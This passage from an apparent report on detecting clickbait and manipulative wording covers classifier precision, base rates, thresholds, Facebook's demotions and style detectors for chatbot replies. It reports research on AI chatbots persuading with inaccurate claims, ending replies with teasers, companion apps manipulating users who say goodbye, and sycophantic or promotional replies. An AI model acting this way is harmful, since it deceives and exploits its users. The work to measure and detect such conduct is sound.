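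The choice of detector also affected what the researchers found about readers. They counted each headline's Facebook shares, comments and reactions, and its Pinterest pins. With three of the detectors, headlines with demonstratives, lists or "wh" words got more engagement than non-clickbait headlines, but with the fourth they did not. None of these comparisons isolates style, because popular headlines may have had better subjects or a better position on the page.

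A builder can use the Upworthy archive for a more direct test. The detector scores all the headlines for each story, and the builder checks whether higher-scoring headlines had higher click rates. Comparing headlines for the same story removes most of the subject's influence, and random assignment removes differences between the groups of readers. If the detector fails this test, the builder can't claim that it identifies wording that makes readers click, though it might still identify wording they dislike.

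### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For a chatbot, the outcome to check may be a changed opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), through experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

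They estimated how much several changes added to the model's effect:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tailoring replies to the participant | 0.43 |
| Training with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies (open models) | 2.32 |
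| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the researchers attribute the last difference to post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

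Strategies that led the model to make more factual claims also tended to persuade more people, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims were often wrong. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

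These models are now old. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of warnings to chatbot users, used the same persuasion prompt as the 2025 study and found 2.01 factual claims per message. That is 2.9 times the 2025 rate. The newer model is the most obvious reason, although the studies also differed in other ways.

The 2025 experiments randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about the factual conversations could have made them persuasive. Two later studies tested this more directly. In one, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of those from elite human debaters. The AI's factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over debaters who had practised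 against it disappeared. The limit also changed the length and pace of the messages, so this study doesn't isolate the effect of the claims either.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used far more stories and metaphors, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

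In that study, a version with half as many words and a third fewer claims reduced belief by 13.8 points, not significantly different from the reduction with the standard version. A few claims that address a believer's actual reasons may work as well as many, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

### Whether a bait detector would notice

If factual claims account for most of the persuasion, a detector of bait style should miss most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly. They counted maximisers (words such as "completely"), boosters (such as "very") and hedges (such as "perhaps"). The AI used fewer of all three than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its persuasive advantage. A detector that relied on intensifying words would therefore be more likely to flag the humans,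 who were less persuasive.

Nobody seems to have run a clickbait detector on these conversations, so we don't know how many messages it would miss. It might flag some just because they contain numbers, which some detectors treat as a sign of clickbait.

Text with many factual claims probably has a distinctive style, full of names and figures, so a builder could instead train a classifier to detect that style. But the classifier would also flag encyclopaedia articles and good medical advice, and it could not distinguish true figures from invented ones.

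Effective persuasion is not necessarily manipulation. When Costello and colleagues told the model to inform people and not to persuade them, belief in the conspiracy theories still fell by 11.6 points. A reasonable person should change their mind in response to relevant, accurate evidence. The same method becomes a problem when the claims are false or selective, and readers may not notice. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

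### Opinions and actions

These results may not predict the effects of engagement-optimised phrasing well, because such phrasing aims at actions such as clicking and replying. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the effect on signing it.

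A second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Asking for gradually larger commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The other strategies included emotional appeals and talk of future regret, which might involve distinctive wording that a classifier could learn.

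Style could therefore be more useful for detecting attempts to influence actions than attempts to influence opinions. But the factual strategy was about two-thirds as effective as the best one, so a detector that caught only the emotional strategies would miss a lot of influence. The experiments also did not test wording meant to keep people chatting, such as a companion app's messages urging a user to stay after they say goodbye.

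### When a small effect is enough

A detector can be useful even if the style it finds barely affects readers, because it can also be used to infer the writer's aim. It is valid for that use if the style is evidence of the aim. A phishing email that fools nobody is still evidence of attempted fraud, and the publisher of a site full of "You Won't Believe" headlines is probably trying to attract clicks, whether or not the headlines work. Upworthy's headlines were evidence of its aim, since its staff chose them by testing which got the most clicks. The inference is weaker for a chatbot, which may have picked up the same phrases from its training data without anyone having optimised them.

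Small effects also add up. The Upworthy tests in Robertson and colleagues' full dataset produced about 5.7 million clicks, and 2.3 percent of that is about 130,000. A publisher that tests every headline can keep and copy the winners, so even a slight advantage can change what it publishes. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* raises a similar concern about sharing, which could give journalists a reason to produce more negative stories. But readers have limited time, so if every site adopted the same wording, part of each site's gain would be clicks taken from the others.

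## Setting a threshold and running the detector

A detector in daily use runs on whatever people post, and most of that may be harmless. The share of its flags that are correct depends largely on the base rate, which is the share of those posts that belong to the target class. When the base rate is low, a classifier that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags.

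### How 95 percent precision becomes 16 percent

Chakraborty and colleagues reported a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90 on headlines of which half were clickbait. Given 1,000 clickbait and 1,000 harmless headlines, their classifier would flag 900 of the clickbait headlines. Those 900 would be 95 percent of all flags, so there would be 900 / 0.95 ≈ 947 flags in total, about 47 of them on harmless headlines. The false positive rate is therefore about 4.7 percent.

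Recall and the false positive rate each describe one class, so they stay the same when the mix changes, as long as the texts within each class are of the same kind. Precision does change. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When a quarter of the texts are clickbait, as in the Webis tweets, πR is 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225 and (1 − π)F is 0.75 × 0.0474 = 0.0355. Precision is 0.225 / 0.2605, or about 86 percent. When 1 percent are clickbait, the two terms are 0.009 and 0.0469, and precision falls to 0.009 / 0.0559, or about 16 percent. In 100,000 texts at that rate, the detector would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 4,700.

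A shortcut converts the precision from any balanced test to the precision at another base rate. A precision of 0.95 on a balanced test means 19 correct flags for every false one. At a base rate of 1 percent, harmless texts outnumber clickbait by 99 to 1, so the detector makes 99 false flags for every 19 correct ones, which again gives a precision of 16 percent.

The more recent model by Michaluk and colleagues has the same problem. On its balanced test, it had a false positive rate of 7.5 percent and a recall of 90 percent. Its precision would be about 80 percent at a base rate of 25 percent and about 11 percent at a base rate of 1 percent.

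To reach 90 percent precision at the 1 percent base rate, a detector with a recall of 0.90 would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent. Verifying a rate that low takes a large collection of harmless texts. Michaluk and colleagues used 2,007, which at that rate would produce about two false alarms on average, too few to distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

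A higher threshold usually gives fewer false alarms and more misses, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a text is clickbait, M the cost of missing a clickbait text and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the text has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Flagging is cheaper when

p > A / (A + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.2, and if a false alarm is 19 times as bad, it rises to 0.95. Michaluk and colleagues considered tuning their threshold but kept the default of 0.5 "for consistency". That default minimises the expected harm from mistakes only if both kinds are equally bad.

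The rule also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 80 percent of texts that score 0.8 are clickbait, and likewise for other scores. To check this, a builder can group labelled held-out texts by score and compare each group's average score with its share of clickbait. If only half the texts that score around 0.8 are clickbait, the builder can convert 0.8 to 0.5 before applying the threshold.

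Michaluk and colleagues call their predictions "well-calibrated" but report only accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC, none of which measures calibration. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would turn 0.8 into 0.64 and leave the AUC unchanged.

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced test set becomes miscalibrated when the base rate changes. On balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that a text is clickbait. If a quarter of the texts are clickbait, the same score means odds of 9 to 3, or a 75 percent chance. If only 1 percent are clickbait, it means odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8 percent chance. A builder who knows the base rate can correct for it, but at a base rate of 1 percent, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the raw score is above 0.99.

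### Warning, demoting and blocking

A warning leaves the headline in place, so readers can ignore the warning if they disagree. A single false alarm does them little harm, which is a reason to set a low threshold. But at a precision of 16 percent, about five out of six warnings would be wrong, and readers would probably stop paying attention to them.

Demoting a post means that fewer people see it. If the detector is wrong, the publisher loses part of its audience, possibly without the publisher or the readers noticing. The threshold should therefore be higher, although a platform can also demote doubtful posts less severely. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) explains that the size of the reduction may depend on the poster's past violations and on the confidence of the system's predictions.

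Blocking removes the headline, so readers cannot see what they have lost. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore based blocking on each reader's choices. Their program replaces most content words with their parts of speech and quoted names with a placeholder, so the headline of a quiz about TV characters becomes a pattern that other headlines can match. It then checks whether a new headline's pattern is closer to those the reader has blocked or those the reader has clicked.

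This method correctly predicted 12 readers' choices about what to block 81 percent of the time. A method that compared topics was right 75 percent of the time, and a combination of the two was right 72 percent of the time. For these readers, wording was a somewhat better predictor than topic.

### The 2016 browser extension

Chakraborty and colleagues built their classifier and the blocking method into Stop Clickbait, a Chrome extension. It sent the text of each link on a page to a server and put a green button beside the links the classifier flagged. Users could click the button to report a mistake or block similar headlines, and could also report clickbait the extension had missed. The server retrained the classifier every day with these reports.

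In April 2016, 37 people used the extension during their normal browsing. From their reports, the researchers calculated an accuracy of 94 percent, a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95. Sixteen users blocked more than ten headlines each, and their feedback suggested that 89 percent of the later automatic blocks were right.

Precision was 1.00 on BuzzFeed but 0.83 on the New York Times. The published figures imply that about a fifth of the New York Times links were clickbait and that the false positive rate there was about 5 percent, close to the laboratory result. The lower precision is therefore roughly what we would expect at that base rate.

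The main weakness of the trial is that users chose what to report. The paper does not explain how unreported links were scored, but if they were counted as correct, every unreported mistake improved the results. Suppose users see 270 links, 100 of them clickbait. The extension catches 70, misses 30 and wrongly flags 50 harmless links. Its true accuracy is 70 percent, its precision 0.58 and its recall 0.70. If users report one in five mistakes, the researchers learn of 10 false alarms and 6 misses. Counting everything else as correct, they would calculate an accuracy of 94 percent, a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.95, which match the published figures.

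The extension may not have been that bad, but the reports could not have revealed it if it were. Misses are especially easy to overlook because nothing on the page marks them. The researchers also shared the extension with their peers, who may have been unusually patient with it.

Daily retraining on the same reports has a similar limitation, because the classifier learns only from the mistakes that annoy users enough for them to report. The trial also did not measure whether the green buttons changed what people clicked.

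### ClickGuard

Michaluk and colleagues' ClickGuard (2026) is a browser extension that works in two stages. On search results and supported news pages, it collects article links, sends them to a server in batches and puts a coloured badge beside each headline. When the user opens an article, it sends the title and text to the server, which returns a percentage score, an explanation based on the style measures, and a one- or two-sentence summary. The extension stores predictions in the browser for reuse.

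The percentage is meant to show how likely the article is to be clickbait. The researchers trained the model on a balanced sample, so the percentage will be too high wherever clickbait is less common than in that sample, unless the extension corrects for the base rate. The paper does not mention such a correction.

The summary could be more useful than the score because it can supply the withheld information even if the classifier is wrong, provided GPT-4o-mini summarises the article correctly. The paper gives no figures for the accuracy of the summaries.

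Michaluk and colleagues describe the extension as real-time but report neither its response time nor a test with users. The best evidence on speed comes from Kuntur and colleagues, who used the same embedding model and needed about a third of a second per headline. At that speed, a page with 30 links would take about ten seconds if the server handled the links one by one. Processing them in batches could be much faster, but downloading the articles would add time.

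Whether people heed a badge also depends on its design. In *A First Look into Targeted Clickbait and Its Countermeasures* (2024), Shrestha, Flood and colleagues had 24 users help design warnings in the form of short stories, then compared four versions in an online survey. They concluded that effective warnings should combine information with a persuasive narrative. A coloured icon has neither. However, a survey can't show how people would react to warnings on every page they visit.

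### Facebook's demotions

Facebook's first measure relied on readers' behaviour rather than wording. El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced in *News Feed FYI* that the company would consider how long people stayed away after clicking a link, and how many of them then liked or commented on the post. A quick return suggested that the link had disappointed the reader. In a company survey, people said 80 percent of the time that they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article. Digiday, a trade publication, objected that the time measure could also hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently.

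The company turned to style two years later. *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016) reports that the first measure had helped, but publishers still relied on clickbait. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld necessary information or exaggerated the story. A program then looked for phrases common in the clickbait and absent from the other headlines, much as spam filters do. Facebook demoted links from Pages (the accounts of publishers and other organisations) and websites that consistently posted clickbait, and lifted the penalty if they stopped.

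Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017) reported in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* that Facebook had begun to judge individual posts as well as their sources. It also used separate signals for headlines that withhold information and headlines that exaggerate, because this detected each kind better. The training collection had grown to hundreds of thousands of headlines, and by the end of 2018 Facebook was demoting clickbait in at least ten more languages.

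In *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, Facebook (2017) extended demotion to posts that ask for likes, comments or shares to gain reach. It exempted requests for help, such as reports of missing children. This exemption is necessary because a plea to share a missing child's photograph can use the same words as engagement bait. The company phased in the penalties on whole Pages over several weeks so that publishers could adapt.

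In April 2025, Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still listed clickbait. Meta removed fourteen of its demotion rules that July, and the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines* does not name clickbait among those removed.

None of Facebook's announcements gives a measured result, so it is hard to say how well the demotions worked. *Facebook's algorithm changes boosted engagement for the UK's leading news publishers* reports that engagement with leading UK news publishers rose around the time of the August 2016 measure. But in late June Facebook had started to favour posts shared by friends and family, so either change could have caused the rise.

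A platform can also undermine its own demotions by later changing its ranking. After one such change, comments rose from about 5 percent to more than 11 percent of engagement with the 100 most-shared posts, according to figures from the analytics company NewsWhip in the Columbia Journalism Review. Most of the heavily commented posts were funny, clickbait-style videos.

### When writers learn what the detector penalises

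Search Engine Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called the popularity of such content "a basic incentive problem" that the company could address by reducing its distribution. This works only if demotion loses bait posts more clicks than the bait wording gains them. If bait wording brings 30 percent more clicks per view, demotion must cut views by more than 23 percent, since 1 / 1.3 is about 0.77. If the detector catches only half of the bait posts, each demotion must cut views by more than 46 percent, because the average cut across all bait posts is half as large.

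Writers can respond to a detector by giving readers the missing information or by removing the phrases it flags. Removing the phrases is often easier. For example, an edit to the celebrity headline lowered its baitness score but still withheld the story. Such an edit would also lower a phrase detector's score, so a company that measured its success by the detector's average score would count it as an improvement.

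Writers can also evade detection by adding harmless text or images to clickbait, which Nofar and colleagues describe as "disguised" clickbait. This could work against measures such as the share of capital letters, which falls when harmless text is added.

Some phrases survive in another format. Facebook's 2016 announcement included "His Reaction Was Priceless" in an example. The phrase appears again in Search Engine Land's *Facebook warns publishers to avoid 'watchbait' tactics*, among the company's examples of video bait. Either the phrase detection did not cover videos or the penalty was too small to eliminate the phrase.

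Signals based on what readers do after clicking are harder to evade by rewording a headline, though if the signal is time spent on the page, publishers might put the answer at the bottom. Before launch, a builder can test how easy the detector is to evade by asking writers to reword 200 flagged headlines until they score below the threshold, without adding the missing facts. The share of rewrites that succeed and the effort they take indicate how much recall the detector could lose.

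### Does bait vocabulary change?

Nobody seems to have tracked how clickbait vocabulary changes over the years and measured how that affects a detector. Kuntur and colleagues write that clickbait has moved from sensational topics towards information gaps and phrasing that provokes rage, but they do not measure this shift.

Research on related tasks shows that text classifiers often get worse over time, some much faster than others. In *Models for Predicting Community-Specific Interest in News Articles* (2018), classifiers trained on 2015 data generally lost only a little accuracy on articles from 2016 and 2017, although some groups of features lasted better than others. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Within 52 weeks, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than random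 guessing. Retraining every quarter largely restored the AUC.

*No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of news comment moderation, found that performance fell as the time gap between training and test data grew, partly because COVID-19 introduced new words. Performance fell much less, or not at all, when the training data was newer than the test data. The paper suggests that news vocabulary accumulates, so recent text still contains many of the older words. This is a reason to keep recent examples in the training data, even if the older collection is larger.

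Computer security may offer the closest parallel to writers who evade a detector. *DRIFT* (2026) examined detectors for the web addresses that malicious software generates automatically. The detectors missed sharply more of these addresses as the gap between training and test years widened, because the generators had changed since training. Clickbait on a platform that penalises it could also change in ways that detectors miss, but headline writers have less room to change because they need phrases that people understand and want to click.

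### Checks while the detector is running

The number of flags is easy to monitor, but it can hide a serious failure. In the earlier example of 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them clickbait, the detector flags about 5,600. If recall falls from 90 to 45 percent because writers have changed their phrases, the number of flags falls only to about 5,100, since most of the original flags were false alarms.

To estimate recall, someone has to label a random sample of unflagged texts. The detector in this example misses 100 clickbait posts among about 94,400 unflagged posts, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one of them. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds more misses for the same amount of labelling.

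Suppose 5,000 of the unflagged posts score just below the threshold. The auditor labels 500 of these and 500 of the other 89,400, and finds eight clickbait posts in the first sample and none in the second. The first sample covers a tenth of the posts near the threshold, so eight clickbait posts suggest about 80 misses there. Among the rest, the rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, or over 500 misses, even though the sample of 500 contained none. Recall could therefore be between roughly 60 and 90 percent. An auditor can narrow this range by combining samples from several weeks, provided the detector and the posts have not changed much over that time.

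A drift test needs two sets of texts. The first is a fixed set on which the builder runs the detector after every software update, to catch faults like the one that probably spoiled snapper's competition result. The second is a new sample, labelled every month or quarter by people who follow the original guide and can't see the detector's scores. If performance drops on the new sample and stays the same on the fixed set, the texts have probably changed. To see whether retraining would help, the builder can train a second model with recent examples and compare both models on texts that neither has seen.

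Appeals can uncover false alarms that matter to publishers, but publishers have little reason to appeal when the detector misses their clickbait. They also can't contest a demotion they don't know about. In its 2016 and 2017 announcements, Facebook told Pages to stop posting clickbait if they wanted to recover their reach, but mentioned no way to challenge a mistaken judgement. Facebook published its list of demotion rules in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021), but a publisher can only use such a list to contest a decision if the platform also reveals which rule it applied to which post. Even then, small publishers may not have the time to appeal, so a reviewer should check a random sample of the flags that nobody contests.

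## Applying a style detector to a language model's replies

Headline detectors don't transfer directly to a chatbot's replies. Headlines are short and stand alone, whereas a reply can be hundreds of words long, depends on what the user said earlier, and normally addresses the user as "you". Many of the features that separate clickbait from news are therefore of little use for classifying replies, and some would flag good answers.

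### Features that misfire

Here is an invented answer to a question about painkillers: "You can take ibuprofen with food. If you have a stomach ulcer, you should ask your doctor first, because it might make the ulcer bleed." About half of its 25 words are stop words, which is typical of Chakraborty and colleagues' clickbait headlines and far more than in their news headlines. The answer also has four second-person pronouns and the speculative word "might", which are enough to give it the maximum score of 1 on the Curiosity part of Michaluk and colleagues' baitness formula. The headline "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" scored only 0.71.

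Other cues mean something different in a chatbot's reply. In a headline, "this" often points forward to the page behind the link, but in a reply it usually points back to the user's question. Numbered lists, which were a BuzzFeed habit, are an ordinary way to set out steps in a reply. A question at the end may be bait, or it may be necessary, as when the answer to an income tax question depends on which country the user lives in.

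A detector that averages over a whole reply can miss a short teaser. A 15-word teaser is only 5 percent of a 300-word reply, so it barely changes the average. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this but produces more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sentences, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in 18 percent of honest 20-sentence replies. Scoring only the last sentence or two makes more sense if the target is a closing teaser.

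A new classifier trained on labelled replies would fix much of this, since it would learn that "you" and full sentences are normal. But it still wouldn't see the rest of the conversation. For example, "Yes, that should be fine" is good advice if the user asked about watering a cactus once a month, but dangerous if they asked about mixing bleach with ammonia.

### Teaser endings

A style detector should work best on teaser endings, which hint at something useful but withhold it. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March 2026 in which ChatGPT users complained about these endings. An answer about wolf cuts, a shaggy haircut, ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make with wolf cuts that can completely ruin it". Another answer ended by offering to "reveal" something "life changing". Such endings work like curiosity-gap headlines, except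 that the user has to send another message instead of clicking a link.

The complaints came four days after OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant. On 16 March, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes* an update to that model to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". In May, it wrote that the model's replacement, GPT-5.5 Instant, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Neither note includes figures.

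The behaviour may not have gone away. *Serious Report*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, objects to forced follow-up suggestions in the later GPT-5.6. The writer had tried to switch them off with custom instructions. One complaint can't show how common the behaviour is. That would require measuring the share of replies with teasers before and after each update.

The phrases OpenAI listed are poor markers, though counting them is the obvious approach. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a journalist asked about heart valve replacement and got a full answer that ended with "If you want, I can also explain", followed by four topics, including survival rates and what having the operation feels like. The journalist called this clickbait, but readers can see from the list what each further answer would cover and decide whether they want it. OpenAI's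 page introducing GPT-5.3 Instant includes an answer about how far an arrow can fly, with a similar "If you want" offer that names the factors a more realistic calculation would include. A detector that searched for "If you want" would flag both replies and miss the one about wolf cuts.

A more promising cue is a closing sentence that mentions something specific, such as "one mistake" or "three reasons", without identifying it. "One mistake to avoid is cutting the top layer too short" uses nearly the same words as such a teaser but gives the information. A classifier trained on labelled endings could probably learn the difference, much as headline classifiers learned to recognise forward reference. It would have more trouble judging whether the withheld information belonged in the answer. For example, someone asking about wolf cuts would presumably want to know about a common mistake that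 can ruin one.

The wording also changes from model to model. In another forum post, *New tendency of ending all messages with “Just say…”*, a GPT-4o user complained that every message ended by telling them what to type to continue, for example "Yes, I'd like to continue". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and a detector built around "Just say" would have been little use against the teasers people complained about in March.

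### Replies to users who say goodbye

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Many earn money from adverts, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so they benefit when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of the chat for four exchanges, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

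The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent leaves Flourish out, and including it brings the average down to 31 percent. (The abstract calls the farewells "real", but they came from a script, so the rates may differ for actual users.)

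In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4, sent a farewell, and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. Those who received the plain goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages. The table gives the average for each manipulative reply and the share of the apps' manipulative replies that used each tactic. Some replies used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

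| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages | What a detector would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | Mostly wording |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | Mostly wording |
| Pressing the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.46 | Wording, and sometimes earlier turns |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | Wording, and whether anything is withheld |
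| Physical or coercive restraint | 13% | 1.59 | Wording, and whether the user asked for role-play |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | Not tested | The user's last message |

The last column is a judgement based on the paper's examples. "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and "You're leaving already?" are both recognisable without context, and the second makes the user's previous message easy to guess. The restraint example, in which the chatbot "grabs" the user by the arm, is just as distinctive, but the same line could be harmless in an adventure story the user had requested.

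Fear of missing out is less clear-cut. The experiment used "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." A helpful reply could begin the same way, as in "Before you go, remember that your second dose is due at eight," but it gives the information straight away. When a chatbot ignores the farewell, it continues with an ordinary question about the user's day, and nothing in the wording reveals the manipulation. The audit found only about 12 of these among 374 manipulative replies, so a good style detector could in principle catch most of what De Freitas and colleagues found.

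The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, was also the closest to clickbait. People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after the plain goodbye. (The paper reports that engagement increased up to 14 times, but its average message counts imply nearly 16.) De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity partly explained this reply's effect, and that anger partly explained why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the increase for any of them.

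Some of the increase may come from politeness, because the manipulative replies all invite an answer and the plain goodbye does not. The experiment did not test a friendly, harmless reply that also invited an answer, such as "Have you got anything nice planned for tonight?" The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and found that about 43 percent of the people had answered politely and 75 percent had repeated that they were leaving. A detector should therefore not treat one extra message as proof that a user was manipulated.

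Farewells are easy to recognise, so a monitor could use them as context. De Freitas and colleagues identified them with a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A program could look for these expressions and then check whether the next reply lets the user leave, which would also catch replies that ignore the farewell. But most conversations contain no farewell. The researchers found one in 23 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12 percent of those in two other collections, although the share was much higher in long conversations.

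### What users notice

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) list eleven types of dark pattern for chatbots in general, not just companion apps. These are conversational moves that steer users towards believing or doing things they otherwise might not. The researchers drew some types from earlier research, including DarkBench, a benchmark of such behaviour, and revised the list after sorting 482 incidents from two public databases.

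They then interviewed 34 people about one scenario for each type. Each scenario had a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, similar in length and tone. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The paper gives these counts for the patterns that people noticed most and least:

| Pattern | Noticed by | Trace in the wording |
|---|---|---|
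| Simulated emotional or sexual intimacy | 31 of 34 | Endearments, sexual language |
| Favouring a brand | 31 of 34 | Product names and prices, which honest answers also contain |
| Simulated authority | 29 of 34 | Claims to hold a licence or qualification |
| Padding the conversation | 19 of 34 | Length, follow-up questions |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 | Praise |
| Hiding the source of information | 15 of 34 | None |

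People and style detectors would probably make different mistakes. A program can count flattering words, but half the participants saw nothing wrong with the flattery, often because they expected an assistant to be nice. Almost everyone noticed the brand favouritism, when the assistant answered a question about the best colour of light for falling asleep with a list of lamps and prices. They could see that the user had not asked for products. Counting the words in the reply wouldn't reveal this, since the same list would be a good answer to someone who wanted to buy a lamp.

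The interviews probably overestimate how much people notice in daily use. Participants saw a neutral reply beside each manipulative one, and after the first scenario they knew what the interviewer would ask. They were also all under 30 and regular users of chatbots. (The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 83 percent, but it also reports that participants noticed about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which is only 68 percent.)

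In the scenario about unwarranted agreement, the user had stopped taking medication and described it as a spiritual awakening. The manipulative reply praised their courage, while the neutral reply advised them to speak to a healthcare provider. One participant found the manipulative reply "heart-warming" until they considered the neutral one, and then felt "deceived by the first answer". Chatbot users normally see only one reply, so someone building a detector can't rely on their complaints to label flattery and agreement, and would do better to have trained labellers apply a written rule.

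### Manipulation in plain wording

A detector might have flagged the reply about medication because it was gushing, but a reply can do the same kind of harm in neutral language. A style detector would have no good reason to flag any of the four invented examples below.

Suppose a user pastes in five loan offers and asks which is cheapest, and the model replies, "Northbank's rate of 4.1 percent is the lowest of the five, and you can apply online." This is true, but it leaves out a fee that makes Northbank's loan the most expensive. Without the fee, the same sentence would be good advice, so a detector would need the terms of all five loans to tell the difference. The factual claims that accounted for much of the persuasion in the experiments raise the same problem, because selectively chosen figures look like any other figures.

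False balance can look like careful writing. For example, a model might reply, "Researchers disagree about whether the 1969 moon landing took place. Some point to the rock samples, while others point to the moving flag." This reply has no loaded words, and its structure would suit a real dispute, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. To tell the two cases apart, a detector would need information about how strong the evidence is on each side. A rule that gave higher scores for hedging and mentioning opposing views would rate the moon landing reply above a plain statement that the landing happened.

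Detecting unwarranted agreement can require more than the reply itself. Suppose a user mentions early in a conversation that they have two months' savings, and later asks for a frank assessment of their plan to resign and sell candles. The model replies, "The plan fits your skills, and the timing is reasonable." This is no more flattering than what a careers adviser might say. To flag it, a detector would need the earlier message about savings and some indication that the user wanted to hear about the risks. If the user had mentioned three years' savings and a list of confirmed orders, the same reply might have been correct.

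An undisclosed promotion can be equally plain, as in "The Alto 3 is a good choice for a small kitchen. It is quiet, fits under a standard cupboard and costs £89." All of this could appear in an independent review. To judge it, a detector would need information about the alternatives, such as an equally good machine that costs £60, and about whether the maker had paid for the recommendation.

ChatGPT has carried adverts for some users since February 2026. OpenAI labels them as sponsored, separates them from the answers, and says that it generates the answers independently of advertising. To test that last claim, an auditor could ask the same shopping questions before and after a company starts to advertise and count how often the answers recommend its products, because nobody could check the claim from the wording of a single reply. Adverts may also become harder to distinguish from conversation.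 Shi and colleagues cite reports of a trial of "sponsored follow-up questions" in conversational search.

### The flattering update of April 2025

At the end of April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable" (Fortune, 2025). Whatever checks OpenAI ran before release did not stop it from reaching users. Almost a year later, the company's notes on GPT-5.3 Instant still described tone and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

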